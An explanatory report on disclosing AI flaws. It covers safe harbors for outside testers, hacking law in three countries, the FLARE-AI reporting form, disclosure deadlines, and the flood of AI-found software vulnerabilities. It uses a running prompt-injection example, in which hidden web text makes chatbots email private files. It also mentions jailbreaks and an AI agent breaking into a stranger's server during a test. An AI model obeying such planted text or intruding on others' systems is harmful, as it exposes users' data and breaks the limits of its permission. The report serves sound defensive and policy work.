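- Do not deliberately access other people's data. If a flaw exposes some, stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies.

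The developer must not be the only judge of whether a tester met these conditions. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic still reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites it in arguing for the protection of outside evaluators. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the argument to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but has done nothing comparable for AI safety research.

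In 2025, many of the same researchers published a broader version, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It proposed the legal safe harbor as part of a complete reporting system, with disclosure programs for all kinds of flaws, a standard report form and standard rules of engagement for testers. If companies adopt the same rules, testers can know before they start what counts as good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) keeps the legal and technical protections and extends them to professional auditors. It notes that companies can use their own websites to publish testing permissions and promises not to retaliate, without waiting for legislation.

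### Could a safe harbor protect malicious users?

If a developer catches someone extracting instructions for a weapon, that person could claim to be a safety tester. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what the person did, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. A user who collected the instructions and reported nothing would not meet the conditions for protection, and criminal law would apply as before. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a developer can study the evidence before deciding whether to sue.

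The argument is less convincing for account suspensions. A developer that sees a customer asking hundreds of detailed questions about a pathogen may have only minutes to decide whether to cut off access. If the customer is later found to have acted in bad faith, they will already have the answers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is telling researchers from malicious users. They suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the developer could suspend accounts as it does now but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent review.

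Vetting makes sense for the most dangerous tests, but it would exclude people without institutional backing. An appeals process would suit most other testers, though honest testers would still face interruptions to their work. Neither would give malicious users much that they don't already have.

The Copyright Office raised a separate concern that high-volume testing uses computing time someone else has to pay for. This objection is stronger against a legal right to test than against a voluntary safe harbor, because a developer who offers a safe harbor can limit the volume of testing.

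### What companies promise now

In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbor for AI research, the nearest thing to a standard promise. Customers that adopt it commit to "refraining from legal action", to "limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service" and to supporting researchers if third parties make claims against them. These commitments cover most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal and extend to safety testing. The announcement does not mention account suspensions or appeals.

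Under HackerOne's guidelines, a company also should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. But companies can choose whether to adopt the AI safe harbor, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in every new program. Adopting the AI safe harbor also does not expand the list of systems that a company has opened to testing.

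OpenAI widened its safe harbor after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, adding "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The new wording might still exclude a pharmacist with no university post. OpenAI's security page welcomes "hackers acting in good faith", but that wording does not commit the company to not suing them.

IBM (2025) protects only research into a "security flaw or vulnerability", and requires testers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". The Justice Department's otherwise similar definition does not mention harm to the company. Read broadly, IBM's wording could exclude an accurate finding that embarrasses the company. The 2024 proposal would have companies promise not to restrict research on the grounds that it goes against their interests.

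### Britain and Belgium

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly gain unauthorized access to a program or data, punishable by up to two years in prison. Access is unauthorized if the person entitled to control it has not consented to that kind of access, so the legality of outside testing depends heavily on the company's permission. Parliament passed the Act without a defense for research, but in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one.

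Belgium has protected vulnerability researchers by statute since 2023, and the current rules are in its cybersecurity law of April 2024. Researchers do not need an organization's permission to test its systems, with exceptions for some sensitive public bodies. They must not intend to defraud or harm, and must do only what is necessary to confirm the vulnerability. They must send a first notice to the organization and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours, and a full report within 72 hours. They may publish only with the center's consent.

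A US researcher who meets the Justice Department's conditions has to trust prosecutors to follow their own policy, whereas a researcher who meets the conditions in Belgian law has committed no hacking offense. But the Belgian protection covers fewer kinds of flaws, because it is limited to weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Other countries may follow. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, lists a Latvian consultation, closed in August 2026, on a safe harbor for researchers.

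### A test that crosses three countries

Suppose the security researcher lives in Belgium, and a company in London sells the chatbot, which runs on rented servers in Virginia. The researcher plants hidden text on a web page, and the text makes the chatbot email a private file from one of the researcher's own accounts to another.

Belgian law applies because the researcher acted in Belgium. If they report on time and meet the other conditions, they are safe from a hacking charge there, but the statute does not bind prosecutors in other countries.

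US law applies because the servers are in Virginia. Federal prosecutors would probably decline the case, since this is security research and the researcher touched nobody else's files. The London company could still try to sue in an American court, and so could the owner of the servers if the test caused it enough loss.

British law is harder to predict. The Computer Misuse Act requires a link with Britain, such as a tester or target computer located there. The company's head office alone is not enough, but storing customers' files on a machine in London is, and a researcher cannot tell from outside where the files are stored. The company could also sue for breach of its terms, which probably specify English law.

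The company could remove most of this risk by adopting HackerOne's AI safe harbor and opening the chatbot to testing. It would give up its own legal claims against the researcher, and its permission would make the access authorized under British law. But the safe harbor covers only systems the company owns or controls. If the company built the chatbot on another developer's model, that developer isn't bound by it and could still ban the researcher or make a legal claim.

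The company and Belgian law also set different conditions. The company might allow publication after 90 days, while the law requires the national center's consent, so the researcher has to follow the stricter rule on each point.

If the product were an image generator and produced a child abuse image, one copy could be in Virginia and another on the researcher's laptop in Belgium. Neither the Belgian statute nor the company's promise would make it legal to keep the image. The researcher would have to stop testing, contact the police, and leave the image out of the report to the company.

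## How can one report reach every organization it concerns?

Suppose the security researcher finds that the hidden web text also hijacks several other companies' chatbots. Each company has its own reporting form, and so do CERT/CC and the public databases. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filing with a dozen organizations could take a day or more. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, because that company has little incentive to warn its competitors. Many people skip the forms and post their jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can also read them.

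The researcher also cannot know everyone the flaw affects. A bank or travel agency may have built the same model into its own assistant without telling the public which model it uses.

### The 2025 proposal for a coordination center

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, called for safe harbors and proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to take over this work. In their post on the paper, Longpre and Appel explain that testers would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report. The report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, list the policies the flaw violates, and include tags to help recipients prioritize.

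The center would send each report to everyone along the supply chain who could help: suppliers of training data, the developer, services that host the model, makers of apps built on it, and government agencies. The public would see the report after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set that delay and handle requests to extend it.

CERT/CC already does much of this for software vulnerabilities, but the new center would also take reports of safety flaws, such as the pharmacist's wrong dose. It would need staff who can judge which companies a flaw affects, and companies would have to trust those staff with details of unfixed flaws. Longpre and Appel do not say who would run the center or pay for it.

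On July 1, 2026, several of the same researchers released FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a free, open-source website that implements the standard report and the routing but has no coordination center. The reporter decides who receives a report, and existing organizations such as CERT/CC handle any coordination.

### How FLARE-AI works

The form has eight steps. The first consists of three yes-or-no questions:

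1. Has the flaw already caused harm, for example to people, rights or property?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If a person answers yes to the third question, the site rejects the report and directs them to the proper authorities. The answers to the other two questions determine whether a report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The pharmacist, who knows of no sick child and no attacker, would answer no to both and file a hazard report. The researcher would answer no to the first and yes to the second, so the hidden text would be classed as a vulnerability.

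The later steps show only the fields that fit the case, so the pharmacist never sees questions about an attacker's resources. Six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Reporters with more to say can fill in up to 30. One optional field holds a session identifier, which lets the developer find the conversation in its logs. Once the reporter selects a chatbot, the form links to its developer's policies so the reporter can check which rule the flaw may break.

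In the last step, the reporter downloads the finished report and sees a list of developers, coordinators and databases that could receive it. The software preselects the ones that match the report, and the reporter makes the final choice.

FLARE-AI stores no reports by default, and people can write and download a report without giving their name. Longpre and colleagues point out that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and that this design lets reporters control who sees their findings.

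The drawback is that nobody can look up whether a flaw is already known or count how many people have run into it. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, compares FLARE-AI to Downdetector, but that site is useful because it adds up users' reports of service outages. The public list of accepted flaws that Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024 would also need someone to keep the reports.

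Longpre and colleagues describe features that would also require someone to store reports, such as letting recipients search past reports, export them in bulk and send status updates to reporters. The promise not to store anything may eventually apply only to reports that people download and never send.

### An illustrative report

FLARE-AI saves each report as JSON-LD, a text format that software can read. The example below uses invented companies and is simpler than a real file.

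```json
{
  "@type": "flare:AIFlawReport",
  "schema:author": "reporter-0417",
  "schema:dateCreated": "2026-11-12",
  "schema:description": "Hidden text on a web page makes the chatbot email a private file to a stranger.",
  "flare:aiSystem": [
    { "name": "Alder Chat", "version": "3.1" },
    { "name": "Birch Assistant", "version": "7" }
  ],
  "flare:classification": {
    "flare:realWorldHarm": false,
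    "flare:maliciousUse": true,
    "flare:csamInvolved": false
  },
  "flare:impacts": ["privacy"],
  "flare:severity": "high",
  "flare:evidence": "Alder: 14 of 50 new sessions. Birch: 9 of 50. Steps attached.",
  "flare:disclosure": "Not yet public. I plan to publish in 90 days."
}
```

JSON is a common way to write data as labels and values. The "LD" stands for linked data, meaning each label has a published definition. Labels that start with "schema" come from Schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites use for ordinary things like names and dates. Labels that start with "flare" come from FLARE-AI's own vocabulary for AI flaws. Two databases that have never exchanged data can therefore interpret "severity" the same way in every report. A real file also includes a plain JSON copy for recipients whose software can't read linked data.

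The author, date and description do not affect the routing. They tell a recipient whom to contact, when the reporter wrote the report and what went wrong. This table explains the other fields, using the routing rules that Longpre and colleagues describe:

| Field | What it tells the recipient | Who receives the report as a result |
|---|---|---|
| aiSystem | Which products and versions to test | The developers of Alder and Birch |
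| realWorldHarm: false | Nobody has suffered harm yet | No one extra; "true" would add incident databases |
| maliciousUse: true | An attacker could exploit the flaw | CERT/CC, as this is a security vulnerability |
| csamInvolved: false | The report may go ahead | No one extra; "true" would stop the report |
| impacts: privacy | What kind of harm to expect | The privacy team at each developer |
| severity, evidence | How urgent the flaw is and how to reproduce it | No one extra |
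| disclosure | How long the recipient has before publication | No one extra |

An optional field for the reporter's country can also direct the report to a developer's compliance staff for that region.

The pharmacist's report would reach fewer organizations. Under these rules, a report of a hazard that involves no attacker goes to the developers but apparently not to CERT/CC, and the incident databases are included only after harm has occurred. The pharmacist could still add AVID as a recipient by hand, since it accepts reports of hazards.

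Tags also cover only the systems the reporter knows about. Suppose the researcher also tried a third chatbot, Cedar, and the attack failed in all 50 sessions. Cedar could still be vulnerable, because an attack that works 5.8% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 50 times in a row (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the researcher leaves Cedar off the report, the software will not select its developer. It also will not select developers whose chatbots the researcher never tried, so someone still has to test the other models.

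Mistakes in the tags can mislead recipients too. Longpre and colleagues publish a sample report about an attack that extracts part of a model's trained parameters. Its system tag is OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, but according to the description, the parameters came from ada and babbage, two other OpenAI models. The report would still reach OpenAI, but staff who relied on the tag might test the wrong model.

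### What reporters and recipients wanted

The team showed prototypes to 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. The largest group was 14 academics, and nine experts worked for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The others came from incident databases, coordinators, bounty platforms, and safety and policy organizations. Security researchers also used the prototype to report real flaws they had found earlier.

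The biggest disagreement was over length, since reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one. Besides technical details, developers asked for the reporter's country, partly to meet their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Security researchers asked for an "unknown" option, since an outsider often cannot tell which model a product uses. As a compromise, the form requires only a few fields and highlights useful optional ones.

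Anonymity was another point of conflict. The prototype required contact details, which help recipients ask questions and agree on a publication date, but reporters who fear retaliation may not want to give any. The released form makes contact details optional and explains why they are useful.

Child-safety organizations suggested filing two parallel reports for abuse material. One would send the evidence to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. The other would go to FLARE-AI and name the model, but contain no images or prompts. The released version of FLARE-AI blocks all reports about abuse material. This protects reporters from sending something illegal, but the developer may hear about the problem only if the specialist body passes it on.

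Other comments led to smaller changes. Academics pointed out that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may do little harm to one person but a lot across a whole society, so the form now has separate ratings for individual and societal harm. The "policy violations" field became "potential policy violations" because the old name sounded as if the reporter was admitting to a violation.

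Longpre and colleagues intend the form for everyday users as well as experts, but they describe no trials with everyday users. The sessions with security researchers revealed confusing terms and missing options, but those sessions can't show whether someone like a pharmacist would complete all eight steps.

### What worked at launch

The paper describes a system that sends reports to dozens of organizations, by email or through direct connections between computers. Zhu and colleagues say the version released in July is a demo that delivers reports to only a few organizations that have agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produces a report file and a list of suggested recipients, and the reporter has to send the file.

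According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, one recipient connected to FLARE-AI is VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Staff at CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review each report from FLARE-AI. If a report warrants action, they contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models, and they can issue a CVE number.

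This is probably the most useful connection for FLARE-AI to start with. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on threat analysis at the university and advised the project, says reporters are "not looking across all the vendors" for the same weakness. CERT/CC can, and it might find that Cedar is vulnerable after all. CERT/CC is much less help to the pharmacist, whose report is not about security.

Neither announcement lists the other connected organizations or gives the number of reports filed. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination. So far, the case for it rests on the consultation and the weaknesses of the existing forms.

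### Leaks and spam

Having no central store removes one target for attackers, but every recipient still holds a copy. If each of 12 recipients had a 1% chance of leaking a report before a fix was ready, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). Longpre and colleagues describe access controls that would give developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information. These controls are part of the direct connections, which were incomplete at launch. Until the controls work, a careful reporter would send the hidden-text attack to CERT/CC and the two developers, and wait for a fix before sending it to public databases.

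A system that makes it easy to send a report to ten organizations can also spread bad reports more widely. A thousand worthless reports, each sent to ten organizations, would create 10,000 items to sort. Otto (2026), in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*, reports that AI-generated security reports have overwhelmed the people who maintain open-source software, and that some have stopped accepting reports. Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of Humane Intelligence PBC, told Knight that FLARE-AI could be useful, but that such projects have to cope with floods of reports, many of them about minor problems.

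Longpre and colleagues accept that people could abuse the sending function if it lacks proper access controls, and they call for continued attention to misuse. Standard fields make reports faster to sort, but a language model can fill them in as easily as it can write an email. Security researchers in the consultation suggested software that recognizes near-duplicate reports by their meaning, but it would need earlier reports to compare against, and FLARE-AI doesn't keep them. CERT/CC could filter reports before they reach developers, but that would move much of the burden to its staff.

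### Disputed categories

FLARE-AI takes its categories of harm from AIAAIC and its categories of flaw from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses. Longpre and colleagues concede that any list reflects particular views of risk, which others may dispute. They respond that the code is open, so an organization that adopts it can add categories or substitute its own list. If many organizations did that, their reports would become hard to compare again. The software can translate between lists, but only where the categories roughly correspond.

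Organizations even differ on which flaws count as security vulnerabilities. Transluce, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, sets a high bar. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a weakness qualifies only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers can use it to do concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible fix exists. Transluce treats most weaknesses in a model's safeguards as "behavioral flaws". FLARE-AI's second question sets a much lower bar, since someone with bad intent could use almost any jailbreak. A report that FLARE-AI marks as a vulnerability may therefore reach an organization that does not consider it one.

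### Small developers, other regions and regulators

Large companies have the resources to connect their own software to FLARE-AI and sort reports automatically. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Emailing reports should help because it requires no engineering, but it still requires an address, and many AI companies have no channel for reports.

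Most of the organizations in the consultation were North American or European, and none of the developers was Chinese. Longpre and colleagues point out that they drew on frameworks approved by the 38 OECD countries and by 44 nations across Asia, Latin America and Oceania. This offers some reassurance about the definitions, but a government's approval of a framework does not show that people in its country could use this form or that local developers would act on the reports. They say future work should include the regions the consultation missed.

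Chowdhury also told Knight that reporting schemes need credible, authoritative organizations behind them. A bill introduced in the US House in June 2026 might provide government support, and members of the FLARE-AI group were consulted on it. A House Science Committee (2026) text of the bill provides for voluntary reporting and a national database of AI flaws. The database could serve as the shared record that FLARE-AI lacks.

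FLARE-AI does not file reports with regulators. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination, not legal compliance, though they say developers could extend the format and that several recipients already have ways to forward reports to the authorities. For now, a company required to report a flaw to a regulator must do so separately, even if the regulator could learn of it through FLARE-AI.

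## When should a flaw be made public?

The researcher who found the hidden-text attack told the developers of Alder and Birch to expect publication in 90 days. Publishing at once would let users disconnect their email from the chatbots and would press the developers to hurry, but attackers could copy the method while it still worked. Waiting gives the developers time to write a fix, but it leaves users unknowingly exposed, and someone else may find the flaw in the meantime.

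### Does publication speed up fixes in software?

Research on ordinary software suggests that vendors release patches faster once a flaw is public. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied how long vendors took to release patches, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. With a hazard model, they estimated the chance that a vendor would release a patch at a given moment if it had not yet done so, and found that disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half.

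Suppose each vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day. Half would release one within about 69 days. If publishing the flaw raises the daily chance to 2.5%, half would release one within about 27 days.

Vendors also patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors responded faster to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had disclosed, perhaps because a well-known coordinator adds pressure, or because CERT/CC picked cases that vendors would have taken seriously anyway. The main results held in a second public dataset. But early disclosure was not randomly assigned, so part of the effect may come from differences between the flaws. Faster patches also don't prove that users were safer, because attackers learned about the flaws too.

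A disclosure deadline is a compromise between publishing a flaw immediately and keeping it secret. Arora, Telang and Xu's *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public-interest body that decides how long a vendor has to patch a flaw before it is made public. The length of that period affects both how quickly the vendor releases a patch and how good the patch is, so the shortest deadline is not necessarily the best.

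### Why the answer differs for AI

A disclosure deadline works when a vendor could write a patch but hasn't done so. It does much less when nobody knows how to remove a tendency from a model. If the developer can't add a filter either, users are no safer after 90 days.

Delay is even less useful for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the old copies, and a malicious user can keep one. A published attack keeps working for as long as people run those copies. Saying nothing, however, would leave companies that built products on the model unaware of the danger. One compromise is to name the affected versions and describe the risk but withhold the attack prompts. The companies can then add a filter or switch models.

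Some flaws, such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter people into bad decisions, cause harm during ordinary use, without any attacker. Keeping such a flaw secret mainly protects the developer's reputation, because attackers would gain little from learning about it, while users who knew could discount the praise or choose another product.

One advantage of hosted models over ordinary software is that a fix reveals much less to attackers. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to find out what the vendor changed. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* that Google's threat analysts think attackers may be using AI to automate this comparison. With a hosted model, outsiders have neither version to take apart.

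### Transluce's policy

Transluce, an independent evaluator that defines security vulnerabilities strictly, published a policy in August 2026 that treats these cases differently. The policy applies to flaws that Transluce's own staff find while evaluating AI systems.

For security vulnerabilities in publicly available systems, Transluce generally tells the developer first and delays publication by no more than 60 days. These vulnerabilities include a few severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce and the developer can agree on a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the attack might work on other models, Transluce may also warn their developers and the companies that host the affected system.

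Behavioral flaws, such as sycophancy, manipulation and hate speech, have no fixed delay before publication. Staff decide case by case whether to publish and whether to warn the developer first. They consider whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during a delay, and whether secrecy would make the public safer.

Suppose Transluce had found both the hidden-text attack and the wrong painkiller dose, and was ready to report them on November 1.

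The hidden text would probably count as a security vulnerability, because attackers could use it immediately and the developer could feasibly fix it by making the chatbot ask the user before emailing a file. Transluce would notify Alder's developer on November 1, along with Birch's developer, because the attack also works on Birch. Transluce would generally publish by December 31. If Alder's developer could show in December that the fix was nearly ready, the two might agree on a date in January.

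The wrong dose would be a behavioral flaw. The developer could quickly instruct the chatbot to ask for a child's age and weight, which is a reason to give it some notice. But parents are using the chatbot now, and a public warning would help them without helping attackers. It would be sensible to tell the developer and publish within days. There would be even less reason to wait for flattery, which has no such quick fix.

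The policy allows five exceptions:

- Information hazards. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, such as how to produce dangerous biological materials. This applies especially to open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch.
- Evaluation integrity. It may keep some attack prompts secret, so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the broader problem or only the published examples.
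- Uncooperative developers. It may give no advance notice to developers that offer no safe harbor or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
- Binding agreements. A confidentiality agreement signed in return for special access may prevent Transluce from following the policy. It promises to keep to the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows.
- Privacy. It may remove sensitive personal information.

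The exception for uncooperative developers gives companies a reason to adopt a safe harbor, but their users bear the risk if an attack becomes public before a fix exists. The policy also counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if a fix is feasible, so a dangerous attack that nobody can fix falls outside the 60-day rule. Transluce then has to weigh the information hazard against the public's need to know. Case-by-case judgment is probably unavoidable there, but the policy provides no outside review of Transluce's decision.

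### The surge in software flaws found by AI

AI also affects disclosure because models have become very good at finding security flaws in ordinary software. CERT/CC, the CVE Program and many companies' security teams handle both these flaws and flaws in AI systems, so a flood of reports about ordinary software leaves them less time for reports about chatbots. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record that more than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a July forum on the growing volume of reports.

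By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for the year, according to the German site KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI.

Published vulnerabilities are increasing faster than those known to be exploited. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports an analysis by Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, which found that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used rose 37%. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. But attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the median time from publication to known exploitation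 at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

Anthropic's public records show where the work piles up. Since April 2026, its Project Glasswing has used Claude models to search for flaws in important software. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software as of November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
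| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers look after open-source projects, often as volunteers. Of the 5,087 reports they received, 3,225 came directly from Anthropic without the outside check. Anthropic says human review limits how many reports it can send.

The number of reported but unpatched flaws has roughly tripled since spring. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes totals of 1,596 reported and 97 patched for May 22, which left 1,499 open. By November, 4,458 were open. The comparison is rough because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its count.

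VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes. Of these, 15 came in the two months to November, while Anthropic added 11,813 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. It also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Many of the reports are recent, so some would be open even if maintainers had plenty of time. On either count, however, flaws have been found much faster than they have been fixed.

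### Proving a discovery without revealing it

The ledger also uses a technique that is useful to anyone who has to keep a flaw secret for a while. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company writes the details of a finding into a document with a fixed format and runs the document through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the document would produce a different string. Anthropic publishes the string immediately and the document only when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the string and confirm that the document is the original.

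A researcher who finds an AI flaw could use the same method to prove that they knew of it before the developer announced a fix. The proof can only go back to the day outsiders first saw the string. In Anthropic's ledger, any earlier dates come from the company's own records. The document must also contain enough detail that nobody can guess it. Users learn only that some flaw exists, which is too little to warn them.

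### Why Anthropic is shortening its deadlines

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces shorter deadlines for flaws its models find in other organizations' software. From January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting keep their seven-day limit. The company is shortening the deadlines because AI can help write fixes and because different models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw.

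Simple arithmetic supports the second reason. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone else finds a flaw, the chance of a second discovery within three months is 14% (1 − 0.95³). If the monthly chance is 20%, the three-month chance is 49%, and cutting the wait to one month lowers it to 20%. The same reasoning applies to AI flaws that are easy to find, such as simple jailbreaks.

But maintainers who already have too many reports will have a third as long to deal with each serious one. Anthropic will also try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. It says it will suggest patches where possible, agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project, and negotiate when a fix can't be quick, as in critical infrastructure.

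Anthropic has had trouble keeping to its existing deadline. In November, it had not published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. That was considerate, but a deadline puts less pressure on maintainers if they expect an extension.

### The PHP flaws and OpenAI's plan

A flaw is hardest to keep secret when it affects a large part of the internet, because many organizations need time to prepare for the fix. In 2026, a group of organizations spent two months preparing fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), the security firm Calif had found one with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, had independently found both.

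OpenAI drew on this experience for a five-stage plan, which Zorz summarizes:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and write a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix.
2. Organizations that need time to prepare get early notice. A hosting company, for example, might test a temporary defense.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix and publication plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
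5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

Maintainers decide who learns of a flaw before it is made public. They consider how many others an organization protects, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each recipient gets only the details its work requires, since every extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak. The group reconsiders the timetable if details leak, attackers exploit the flaw early or repairs stall.

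OpenAI has asked for advice on how long the secrecy should last and how to repair old versions that no longer get updates. It has also asked whether governments and operators that have lost administrative access to their own systems should use a flaw to break in and patch them.

The plan would suit the hidden-text attack if the flaw were in a model that banks and travel agencies had built into their own assistants. The developer would prepare a fix, the banks and agencies would test it, and the public would learn of the flaw afterwards. The plan is a poor guide for flaws without a fix, because its later stages all depend on having one.

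### How a backlog grows

The OpenSSL project, which makes widely used encryption software, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month, but by August 2026 it was getting roughly 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). If a team received 70 reports a month and could check only 50, it would have a backlog of 100 after five months, and a new report would wait two months for its turn. Under a 60-day deadline, the finder could publish the flaw before anyone had read the report.

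Removing duplicates can make a large difference. The table assumes that software recognizes them at no cost:

| Share of duplicates removed | Reports left per month | Backlog after a year | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 240 | 4.8 months |
| 20% | 56 | 72 | 1.4 months |
| 40% | 42 | None | None |

The backlog stops growing once the team can discard 20 of the 70 reports, or about 29%. These shares are plausible. Anthropic marked about 1,650 of the 7,349 entries in its ledger, more than a fifth, as duplicates of its other findings. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same AI tools.

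In practice, recognizing a duplicate takes some effort. Suppose the team has a backlog of 240 reports when it starts removing duplicates, and 40% of all its reports are duplicates. The team clears the backlog in 18 months if recognizing a duplicate takes no time, but needs 68 months if it takes a fifth as long as checking a new report, because almost no spare capacity is left.

Duplicate reports are probably harder to identify for AI flaws, because jailbreaks that are worded differently are hard to match. A team should record duplicates before setting them aside. If five people have found a flaw independently, an attacker may well find it too, which makes the fix more urgent.

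### Low-quality reports and bounties

In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg permanently ended the paid bounty for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Others kept paying but changed their terms. For example, GitHub split its bounty, and Anthropic required a working demonstration.

Since then, the reports have improved and the workload has kept growing. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, told Poireault that maintainers have had to handle large numbers of genuine findings since spring 2026. Ending a bounty discourages people who send junk hoping to be paid, but it does not stop an AI company that sends reports for free.

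Many reports are still wrong. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Stenberg examined 34 of the 45 reports that curl had received from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and another six were of low severity. Anthropic's 94% confirmation rate does not contradict this, because it covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed. Results from one project are also weak evidence about the other 679 projects.

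Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, according to KIberblick. Anyone can see what others have reported, and the maintainers no longer have to handle minor flaws in secret. However, a reporter could underrate a serious flaw and publish it. AI developers could try the same approach for behavioral flaws that attackers can't use, such as the wrong painkiller dose, and keep their private channels for attacks like the hidden text.

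## How could companies share what went wrong in their own systems?

Companies discover many AI failures themselves, often in logs that nobody else can read. For example, an AI agent might break into a stranger's server during a test, or try and fail. Other companies that run similar agents could learn from either event, but only if the first company tells them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for this information: preventing repeats, spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. The reporting company bears the burden of sharing it, even though most of these benefits go to others.

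### Why companies keep failures to themselves

A company's written account of a failure can help the victim sue, drive away customers, give rivals a sales argument and reveal how an unreleased product works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote in May 2026 that sharing safety information depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value when participants fear exposure.

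Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $2 million in claims and lost business, while staying silent would cost it $10 million if the story came out anyway. On money alone, silence is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. Legal protection for companies that report would lower the cost of reporting, penalties for concealment would raise the cost of being found out, and better outside monitoring would raise the chance of discovery.

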